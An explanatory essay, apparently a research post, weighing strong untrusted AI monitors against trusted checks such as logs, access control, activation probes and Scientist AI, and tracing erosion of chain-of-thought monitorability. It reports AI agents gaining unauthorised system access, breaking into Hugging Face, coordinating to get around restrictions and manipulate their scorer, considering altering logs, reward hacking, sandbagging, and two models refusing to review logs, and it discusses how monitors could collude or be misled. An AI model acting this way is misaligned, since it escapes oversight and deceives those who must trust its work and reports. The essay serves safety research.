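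Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in August, after nearly a year at "very low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used that phrase for the models of summer 2025, and Anthropic repeated it in February. In April it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable in a more capable model. Three days later, it corrected the text, which had implied that its attempts to defeat the training monitor covered the full system, when they had covered one key component. The rating was still "very low" on 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistaken "low" in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

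The August rating was "low". Anthropic attributed this to recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, and wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". So the change reflects less confidence overall, and Anthropic did not attribute it to collusion. thezvi is less reassured and leans towards "medium". Much of the August case depends on the claim that the models have no strong ability to act covertly, and Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. A low c would also be hard to defend without this claim.

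### The misses that came to light

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered the incidents only after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A better monitor would have made little difference to sessions it was not assigned to read.

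Anthropic announced several changes in its post of 31 August. A new classifier watches evaluations in real time for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, then added a similar classifier to them, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. It extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents.

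Blocking an action is much better than reading about it half an hour later, but it makes false alarms more harmful, since each one ends a task that may have been legitimate. The classifier covers a fairly narrow set of acts, and recognising an attempt to leave a test environment should usually take less skill than judging a subtle edit to error handling. The case for a strong monitor is therefore weaker for this kind of check than for code review.

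By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated monitors flagged. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so training continued on flawed environments for longer than it should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Supporters of strong monitors can fairly point out that missing coverage, a bad filter and mistaken reviewers have known remedies, and that none of them involves collusion. But these failures also leave more evidence than collusion does. An auditor can find an environment that nobody monitored, or a correct alarm that somebody dismissed, whereas a colluding monitor leaves only a low score among thousands. For rare and serious acts, Anthropic's record would therefore look much the same whether c was 2% or 20%.

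## The case for weaker monitors and checks that cannot collude

Because Anthropic's record leaves the chance of collusion so uncertain, some researchers and security engineers prefer checks that cannot collude with an agent, or very probably would not, even if those checks catch less. The options include small models, network logs, limits on what the agent can access, and formulas applied to its internal state. The most ambitious proposal is a capable AI system with no goals of its own.

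### A failure rate that developers can measure

Suppose a developer plants 200 acts of sabotage and a trusted monitor catches 120. Its catch rate is about 60%, or roughly 53% to 67% allowing for sampling error. An untrusted monitor catches 180 of the same 200, so q is about 90%, but a colluding monitor that recognised the planted cases would have scored just as well. If the developer knows only that c is between 0 and 50%, the untrusted monitor's real catch rate is between 45% and 90%.

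The untrusted monitor still does better on average when c is below 33%. But the trusted monitor does better in the worst case, which may matter more to a developer deciding how much access to give an agent. Company owners make a similar choice when they pay for an honest outside auditor.

The trusted monitor's misses are also easier to plan for. If it can't follow changes that span several modules, testers can discover this, and the developer can send all such changes to a person. An untrusted monitor that colludes would leave no such pattern, because it would stay silent on whichever cases it was hiding.

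As with any honeypot test, the measured 60% is too high if the planted sabotage is cruder than the agent's own, and it becomes less accurate with every upgrade of the agent.

The developer still has to show that a small model is honest, but this takes less proof than for a strong monitor because the developer can study one small model for years and keep using it. Each new strong monitor starts without a track record.

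An agent may still mislead a monitor that isn't colluding with it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, reports in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that a misleading explanation led a small monitor to approve bad work despite a warning. Developers can at least find this weakness by testing. They can also hide the agent's explanations from the monitor, but they then lose whatever the chain of thought would have revealed.

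### Permissions and logs

Some security engineers would rather not depend on a model at all. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools to AI monitors. He worries that a misbehaving model may suspect another model is watching and try to deceive it. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic did not monitor their networks carefully enough. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, likewise says that tools for observing agents in real time are not yet standard, even at AI companies.

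Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, similarly thinks companies should control what AI agents can access the same way they do for ordinary users. He sees nothing fundamentally new in agents from a security point of view.

Access control removes the opportunity to misbehave. In Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a programmer describes how his coding agent twice sent code to a shared repository without asking. The agent had instructions never to do this in a file it read at the start of every session, but he had also given it the access to do so. Withholding that access would have stopped it. In the Anthropic evaluations that led to break-ins, Claude was likewise told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online.

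*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that, without enforcement, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of task runs, depending on the setting. When code checked the agents' actions, those violations became impossible, and the agents did no worse at their tasks. This works only for rules that someone can write as code. A program can block an agent from deleting a record without a supervisor's approval, but it can't generally recognise that an edit makes other software less secure.

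That leaves a large gap. The agent in the invented coding session needed permission to edit the four modules, and it made no unusual network connections. A complete log would contain the edit that disabled the access check, but somebody would still have to understand what that edit did.

Someone also has to review the large volume of data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, was one of three auditors who investigated. According to Inc. Russia, he said there was too much data to work out what had happened without AI.

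Using AI to read logs raises the problem of trust again, but less severely. Reading a log doesn't change it, so an investigator can give the same log to several unrelated models and check the lines they cite. If one model conceals something, a later reader can still find it.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* is a good example of what outsiders can learn this way. Its researchers used public edit histories to reconstruct about 18,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI agents, which had shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers could not recover some deleted pages or see the agents' chains of thought, so they are unsure about motives. The incident is less encouraging for access control, because the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Logs can fail too if agents are able to alter them, and MINT Research's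 *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) records that agents considered doing so in July.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, agrees with security engineers that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But it does not expect decades-old security methods to be enough for more capable agents without much new research.

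Companies can combine these checks with AI monitors. Tailscale (2026) sells a gateway that denies access to AI models by default and keeps audit logs. It has also partnered with Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive models, to build Apollo's AI monitor into the same gateway. Pennarun's company therefore has a commercial interest in access control, but doesn't treat it as a complete substitute for AI monitoring.

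### Reading a model's activations

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute what to write next. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads those numbers. It multiplies each activation a by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold t:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

To build a probe for lying, researchers record the model's activations while it makes statements they know to be honest or dishonest. They then choose the probe's weights to best separate the two groups. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, sells small classifiers based on activations, and Inc. Russia describes their signal as harder to fake than outward behaviour.

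A probe only computes a sum, so it has no goals that could lead it to collude or withhold a result. It also needs little skill of its own. FAR.AI argues that methods of this kind can use a model's internal representations to reach knowledge that the model has but does not express. If this is right, developers would not need ever more powerful trusted monitors, and a probe may keep up with stronger agents better than a small model can.

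A developer could also apply a probe to an untrusted monitor. If a strong monitor gives the access-check edit a score of 8, a probe on its activations might show whether the monitor missed the problem or detected it without reporting it.

The case for relying on lie detection is still weak. FAR.AI says its early results suggest promising robustness under adversarial pressure, but it develops these methods itself. It also thinks that deploying an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard is risky.

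False alarms could be a serious problem. If a session contains 500 statements and the probe wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 39% of harmless sessions will set off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A developer with 20,000 sessions a week would have nearly 7,900 flagged sessions to review and might have time to read only 50. It could require several alarms before sending a session to a person, but would then miss an agent that lies only once.

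A probe can also fail without any intent to deceive. Its weights depend on the examples it was trained on, and a model that lies on instruction may have different activations from one that is hiding sabotage. If the alarms stop after an agent is trained against the probe, the agent may have become more honest, or its activations may have changed in a way that the probe doesn't detect.

### Scientist AI

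*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The proposal tries to combine the understanding of a strong monitor with the reliability of a simple check. Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail, a check that every action must pass before an agent can carry it out.

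For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the patch violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. It would block the patch if that probability exceeded a threshold.

The proposal's supporters expect such a system to be honest because of how they would train it. Today's models learn partly by imitating human writing and partly from rewards for the results of their actions. Bengio and colleagues think both can teach a model unwanted goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may help explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, which is close to what a colluding monitor would do.

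A Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" as a fact to explain, and estimate separately whether X is true. It would learn from a fixed dataset and receive no reward for what happens after people act on its predictions. It would keep no memory between questions, which should make it harder to sustain a long-term plan.

The 2025 paper adds an argument from simplicity. The system would favour short theories of the world, and each extra bit of description would halve a theory's initial probability. A theory that needed 10 extra bits to encode a hidden agenda would start out about 1,000 times less likely than the same theory without one.

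LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, has since developed a more formal case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the core of the system the Predictor and set a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the honest answers, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance would be at most one in a million.

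Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and such patterns are rare. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They measure neither quantity, and their proof assumes that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors.

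The argument about many questions applies better to a long campaign than to a single missed act. The paper deals with harms that require either many errors or very large ones, but a monitor can do damage with one small error. If an honest estimate of harm would have been just above the blocking threshold, a slightly lower score would let the action through.

Other limits matter for monitoring. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or text written to manipulate the Predictor. Manipulative text is a concern because a guardrail would have to read text from agents that may want its approval. The paper also describes what the system for labelling the training data must achieve, but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

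Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term, though these would not be perfectly reliable. Such a guardrail would be an ordinary AI monitor, and the developer would still have to establish that it was honest.

A related objection to the full version is that a guardrail that can follow the four modules as well as the agent can could also hide what it finds. Supporters reply that the danger comes from goals, and that capability alone would not make the guardrail collude. They also claim that more computing power would bring it closer to the honest answer, so it should become safer as it improves. In their view, a hidden goal would have to appear in the guardrail's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises.

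Bengio and colleagues concede that a Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so its explanations could omit something important. The 2025 paper also says more research is needed to establish whether the guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. *AI Safety* therefore proposes combining a Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which could still stop an action that the guardrail wrongly approved.

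## The case that both kinds of monitoring have an expiry date

Supporters of strong monitors and supporters of weak ones both assume that agents will keep leaving evidence a monitor can use. Today's agents usually leave it by writing out much of their reasoning in plain language and by storing memories and exchanging messages as text. These features come from how companies currently build models, and they could disappear as companies try to make models faster or more capable.

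The fullest version of this argument is *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report. Taylor and four co-authors reviewed the literature, did their own analysis and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. They conclude that current oversight will probably degrade unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace it.

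### What monitors get from today's models

UK AISI divides the evidence into four "oversight surfaces": a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions, and the messages AI systems send each other. *Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways this evidence could get worse.

The chain of thought is so useful for monitoring because models currently need it. Standard architectures cannot reason through many steps without writing them down, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A model working on a hard problem therefore has to write part of its plan where a monitor can read it. This especially helps weak monitors, because a written plan to disable an access check is much easier to follow than the code that does it.

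Models' need to reason in writing could disappear. In a latent reasoning architecture, the model does its long reasoning in internal states that people can't read. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Even without a new architecture, models may get better at solving problems with little or no written reasoning, or at controlling what their written reasoning reveals.

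The other surfaces also have weaknesses. An agent might store its memories as lists of numbers instead of sentences, so a monitor would see it consult a memory but not what the memory contained. It might also keep learning between sessions, in which case it will have changed somewhat since it passed last month's tests. Further training can change how a model represents concepts internally, so a probe built for the old representations may stop working.

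In the simple model, losing the chain of thought would lower both catch rates. Suppose the trusted monitor's catch rate falls from 30% to 10% and the untrusted monitor's from 85% to 50% (invented numbers again). The break-even chance of collusion rises from 65% to 80%, which makes the untrusted monitor look like a better choice. But if the actual chance of collusion is 30%, the untrusted monitor's average catch rate drops from about 60% to 35%. The developer also loses the monitor's own chain of thought, one of the few ways to find out whether it was colluding.

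### How to read the ratings

Taylor and his co-authors rate the pathways for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems have fully automated AI research and development. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and the top rating means the pathway would substantially compromise a channel of oversight with no clear fallback. The pathways that weaken AI monitors appear in the same group as those that weaken the chain of thought, because AI systems increasingly read the chain of thought.

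The ratings stop at full automation and do not cover substantially superhuman systems. A mild rating therefore offers no reassurance to someone who expects full automation soon, and monitors would probably struggle most in the period the ratings leave out.

Taylor and his co-authors are fairly confident that at least one pathway will cause serious damage, though they are unsure about any particular one. If ten pathways each had an independent 20% chance of causing serious damage, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. But a developer that relies on several surfaces can survive the loss of one. If three surfaces each had a 60% chance of failing, all three would fail 22% of the time if the failures were independent, and up to 60% of the time if they shared a cause. Some causes are probably shared, since a more capable model may be better at recognising tests, reasoning without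 writing, and choosing actions that look innocent. Taylor wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

Taylor and his co-authors still don't recommend giving up on monitoring, and they think developers could probably have prevented some past failures by using existing techniques. According to UK AISI's summary, these techniques largely work well on today's systems. Speaking only for himself, Taylor calls current oversight "not great, not terrible". He thinks people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, but have much more trouble when a model is unaware of its own flaw, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

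The main advice is to use varied methods, including monitors that read reasoning, monitors that read actions, behavioural tests and probes. Developers should avoid training against the most informative signals, so that they keep at least one independent check. A company arguing that a model is safe should state which properties the argument depends on and forecast how long they will last. For example, Anthropic's case for its monitors depends heavily on its models having no strong ability to act covertly, so the company would need to forecast when that will stop being true.

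### Signs of erosion

An experiment by OpenAI and several universities shows why reading a model's reasoning has worked so far. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks with extra instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or changing its style. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models that rarely control their reasoning when asked would probably also have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

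Those models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's newer Astra model is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its chain of thought and substantially better at completing tasks without one, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites OpenAI and UK AISI. The paper also cites an Anthropic disclosure about training that put pressure on a model's reasoning and might have made that reasoning a less reliable signal.

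UK AISI has tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in its tests of models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is stronger evidence than the May report's, which came mainly from interviews and existing literature. But monitors won't necessarily miss more sabotage as soon as these properties weaken. An agent that can work without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its reasoning when told to may not do so unprompted.

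There is also some evidence against the gloomiest view. Training a model to reason more briefly makes it cheaper to run but risks removing text that is useful for monitoring. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that this training does not always make the reasoning less useful for predicting a model's decisions or showing when something has influenced its answer. The researchers could not test long agentic tasks with hidden objectives, because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably. The result is encouraging about small models but doesn't settle much about the agents that companies most need to monitor.

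Monitoring can also become less effective without any change in how models reason. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a typical AI developer. They found that a new model behaves differently from the old one from day one, but the monitor applies the old model's rules until someone updates them. Staff also tend to remove rules that have never flagged a real problem, though some of these may guard against rare ones. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, any consistent blind spots they have can end up in the tests meant to catch them.

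Outsiders would have trouble seeing this happen. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but if employees notice only the obvious cases, this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

### Would it be enough to watch what agents do?

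The experts in UK AISI's interviews disagree about whether developers can prevent harm by watching an agent's actions and blocking or undoing the suspicious ones. If this works, a company could safely use an agent without knowing its goals. Otherwise, the company needs stronger evidence that the model is aligned before deploying it.

An agent can do harm only through what it does or tells people, and a complete log of both doesn't depend on the agent writing out its reasoning. The developer can also restrict the agent until most harmful acts are impossible or conspicuous, and require a person's approval for the riskiest of the rest. Those who think these measures are enough can add that evidence of alignment comes largely from tests, and Taylor and his co-authors say that models' ability to recognise tests already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. A developer who waits for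 firm evidence of alignment could therefore wait a long time or end up accepting weaker evidence.

The argument for needing prior evidence starts with actions that look harmless when the agent takes them, like the edit to the access check. A more capable agent can probably do more of its damage this way, and the developer might discover the harm too late to undo it. Restricting the agent further might help, but a coding agent that can't change error handling isn't very useful.

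In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. After finding the answers to their test, the OpenAI agents kept coordinating and turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Such agents would presumably try to understand and manipulate a monitor too.

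Cotra's point is persuasive about safeguards that stay the same while agents improve. Developers can upgrade monitors too, but they then rely on models whose honesty is harder to establish. Watching actions may be good enough for some time if a company can reverse the harm. But when a single act can't be reversed, a monitor that misses even a few percent of attempts is a poor substitute for good evidence that the agent won't try.

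That evidence does not yet exist to the standard required. UK AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that being able to see what agents are doing is even more important because nobody has solved alignment. A company can decline to deploy a model that it cannot show to be aligned. If it deploys the model anyway, the weakness of monitoring is a reason to limit what the agent can do, not to stop monitoring it.

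### Monitoring behind alignment

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* describes monitoring as part of a larger defence. It presents alignment and control as two broad ways to make models safe to deploy, with control covering the mechanisms that detect and halt misbehaviour. Alignment has improved, but models still occasionally misbehave, so the paper treats several layers of defence as critical.

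*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a Substack survey by miclchen, quotes OpenAI as saying that it can't confidently estimate how much its monitor misses in real traffic without dedicated tests. OpenAI plans such tests, including some for collusion between monitor and agent. It also acknowledges that this approach depends on models remaining monitorable, and that catching obvious problems doesn't rule out subtler ones.

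Cotra would put more effort into the agents' motives. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop the science and minimum standards needed to produce models that aren't motivated to cheat, backed by uniformly enforced rules. Monitors would then matter less because there would be less cheating to catch, though nobody would have to switch them off. She is not calling for a halt to AI development with the rules she proposes in the interview.

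Uniform rules could also help preserve monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum warns that technical and commercial pressures could make models' reasoning unreadable. If latent reasoning turns out to be cheaper or more capable, a company that keeps using readable reasoning will be at a disadvantage unless its competitors do the same. The Forum recommends preferring architectures that need written reasoning until other methods offer similar insight, but only "all else equal", a condition rarely met in a competitive market.

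### What a temporary safeguard can buy

A monitor that will eventually fail can still be worth running if developers expect better methods to be ready before it does. *Loss of Oversight* therefore proposes preserving existing methods for longer and speeding up work on their successors.

Monitoring also helps the alignment research that might replace it. Anthropic found the training fault in Mythos Preview because it could read the model's notes to its reviewer, and then discarded the affected training. Each such discovery shows alignment researchers one way training goes wrong. Taylor and his co-authors also rank the chain of thought among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act, so someone who would prefer to slow AI development has a reason to want it to stay readable.

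The value of the extra time depends on whether successor methods work. Probes are already entering production use, but more advanced ways of reading a model's internals are not ready for broad safety-critical use. Many of the interviewed experts think that training models to report their own misbehaviour could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight. UK AISI's experiments suggest that simply asking models is not enough. Models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

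Overseers may come to depend on AI help just as it becomes less reliable. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes oversight as a race in which people need AI assistance to keep up. This works while they can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour, but if they fall behind, they lose that assistance too. The Hugging Face investigators were already in a mild version of this position, because they needed AI to get through the data and one of the agents they used had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

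EleutherAI does not think monitoring will inevitably fall behind, since advanced AI should also become better at building monitors. It is hard to predict whether it will help, and the outcome may depend on what developers do early on. This is a reason to use today's more readable models to build and test the next monitors while people can still check much of the work.

The time gained from monitoring is wasted if companies use it mainly to give agents wider permissions, or if nobody notices when the protection stops working. Developers therefore need a measure they can repeat with each new model. *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The score can mislead a company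 with few reviewers. A monitor that catches 60% with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% scores only 0.60, but would be far more useful than the 0.72 monitor to a company with 20,000 sessions and 50 weekly reviews.

Outsiders would need such figures too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught its agents' activity if it had been running, and adds that this protection lasts only while the reasoning remains monitorable. The Frontier Model Forum stops short of recommending that companies publish the reasoning itself, because outside pressure could push developers to make it look more presentable. Companies could avoid that problem by publishing catch rates and false-alarm rates for each new model and keeping the transcripts private.

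## How much more a stronger monitor catches

The dispute between supporters of strong and weak monitors depends first on the gap between q and p. If an honest strong monitor catches only slightly more than a weak one, even a small chance of collusion makes the strong monitor a bad choice. Public measurements are scarce, and some of the most useful come from transcripts that METR collected while testing AI agents.

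### Catch rates on METR's transcripts

METR (2025) had begun using AI monitors in its evaluations without a good way to check them, so it built MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR focused on reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

METR found 103 runs in which an agent reward hacked without being prompted to. It found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model delete any mention of those instructions from the agent's reasoning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, and GPT-5 did best overall.

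A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with GPT-5, the much smaller GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging.

Better monitors therefore helped a lot in detecting reward hacking but hardly at all in detecting sandbagging. This is probably because a reward hack usually leaves traces in the agent's code, while sandbagging can look like an ordinary failure. METR expects some sandbagging to be undetectable from a single transcript, however good the monitor is. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to identify models trained to underperform by examining their transcripts, and had very little success with either automated tools or human readers.

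METR's data also give some idea of the difference between large and small monitors. One of its measures, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad transcript higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. On reward hacking, the best monitor reached 0.96, while the estimate for o4-mini, a smaller model, ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

The difference in catch rate is larger than the difference in AUROC suggests. Suppose the scores for bad and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch about 80% of bad transcripts, and one with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch about 41%. The break-even collusion probability would be 49%. These estimates are rough, because real monitors' scores tend to cluster at 0 and 10, and the best monitor's measured catch rate was 87%, not 80%.

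The smaller monitor missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the clock its scorer relied on and left a comment about the trick in the code. o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR thinks better prompts, further training and more capable monitors would prevent many such errors. It spent little effort on its own prompt, so all these monitors could probably do better.

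However, the tests are easier than the monitoring companies most need. Every agent in MALT dates from October 2025 or earlier, so Astra was checking much weaker models. An untrusted monitor that checks a copy of itself doesn't have that advantage. METR also warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that a capable agent might be subtler. The catch rates are best read as estimates of q for fairly obvious misbehaviour by weaker agents.

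Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept their prompt close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. A refusal is much less dangerous than collusion, because the company sees it immediately and can give the session to another monitor, but a model that refuses still adds nothing to q.

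### What a 5% false-alarm rate costs

METR can tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate because its researchers can review the flags during an evaluation. That is harder for a company that monitors all its agents. Suppose the company from the earlier examples, with 20,000 sessions and 50 reviews a week, uses a monitor that catches 87% of bad sessions. The usefulness of the flags depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad. METR says we can't infer the base rate from the frequencies in MALT, so the base rates below are assumptions.

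| Base rate | Bad sessions | Bad sessions flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 174 | 990 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 17 | 999 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.7 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers who pick 50 flagged sessions at random will see fewer than one of the 20 bad ones on average.

The company would do better to read the highest-scoring sessions first, which amounts to setting a stricter threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.15% produces only 30 false alarms a week. Under the bell-curve assumption, the strong monitor then catches about 31% of the 20 bad sessions, or roughly six, and the weak one catches about 6%, or roughly one.

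Both monitors catch much less at this threshold, but the strong one now catches about five times as much as the weak one, up from about twice as much. The break-even collusion probability rises from 49% to 81%. A company with few reviewers therefore has more reason to risk an untrusted monitor than a test at 5% suggests. The exact numbers depend on the tails, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable, so a developer should measure catch rates at the threshold it will actually use. METR sees significant room for improvement where reviewers can accept very few false alarms.

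Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. However, the estimates are less reliable when the behaviour is rare, as the sabotage that worries people most presumably is. To estimate prevalence, a company subtracts the false alarms it expects from the flags it gets. If 1% of sessions are bad and the company thinks its false-alarm rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, it will estimate 1.1%. If only 0.1% are bad, the same small error gives an estimate of 0.22%, more than twice the true rate.

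### How fast weak monitors fall behind

MALT can't show what happens as agents pull ahead of their monitors, because its transcripts stay the same. To study this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different ability play games against each other. One player, the Houdini, tries to get something past the other, the Guard. Each model receives a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is H and the Guard's is G, then

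chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, then flatten once the model plays about as well as possible. The slope of the rising part is the important number for monitoring because it measures how much skill at overseeing, or at escaping oversight, comes with each gain in general ability.

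The slopes differed between games. In debates, where the Guard judges which of two debaters is right, stronger models were better Guards but not better Houdinis. The same was roughly true of a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer. In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, stronger models were better in both roles, but they gained more as Guards. When the Houdini's job was to hide a backdoor in a short program, its rating rose steeply with general ability while the Guard's stayed nearly flat.

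In a hypothetical example, an agent and its monitor start with equal general ability, and the developer then upgrades the agent by 200 points. The developer can leave the monitor as it is or upgrade it by the same amount.

| Guard slope | Houdini slope | Guard wins, old monitor | Guard wins, upgraded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 28% | 33% |

In the first row, the old monitor does only a little worse than before, and upgrading it brings a large improvement. In the second row, the old monitor falls far behind and quickly loses its value, but a developer who accepts the risk of collusion to use a stronger one gains only five percentage points.

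The backdoor game's results resemble the second row, but they are limited evidence. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. Even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The programs were short, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. A Guard's ability might matter much more for code that spans several modules, like the edit in the invented coding session.

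Engels and colleagues also studied whether a developer could work up to a strong monitor in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. If both slopes are 1 and a single stage across a 400-point gap would succeed half the time, two stages of 200 points would each succeed about 76% of the time, and both would succeed about 58% of the time. Three stages would do slightly worse, at 56%.

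For a gap of 400 points and the best number of stages, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in debate, so even the best figure is poor. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

These projections come from straight lines fitted to simplified games, in which the researchers had told the Houdini to be deceptive, so the percentages probably won't transfer to real monitoring. The more useful finding is that weak monitors fall behind at different rates. A developer could measure the slopes for its own tasks with each new model.

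### What the chain of thought adds

A monitor's catch rate also depends on what the agent writes down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses an AI model to score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks, but the researchers say their method measures only how readable reasoning is by default and can't replace tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

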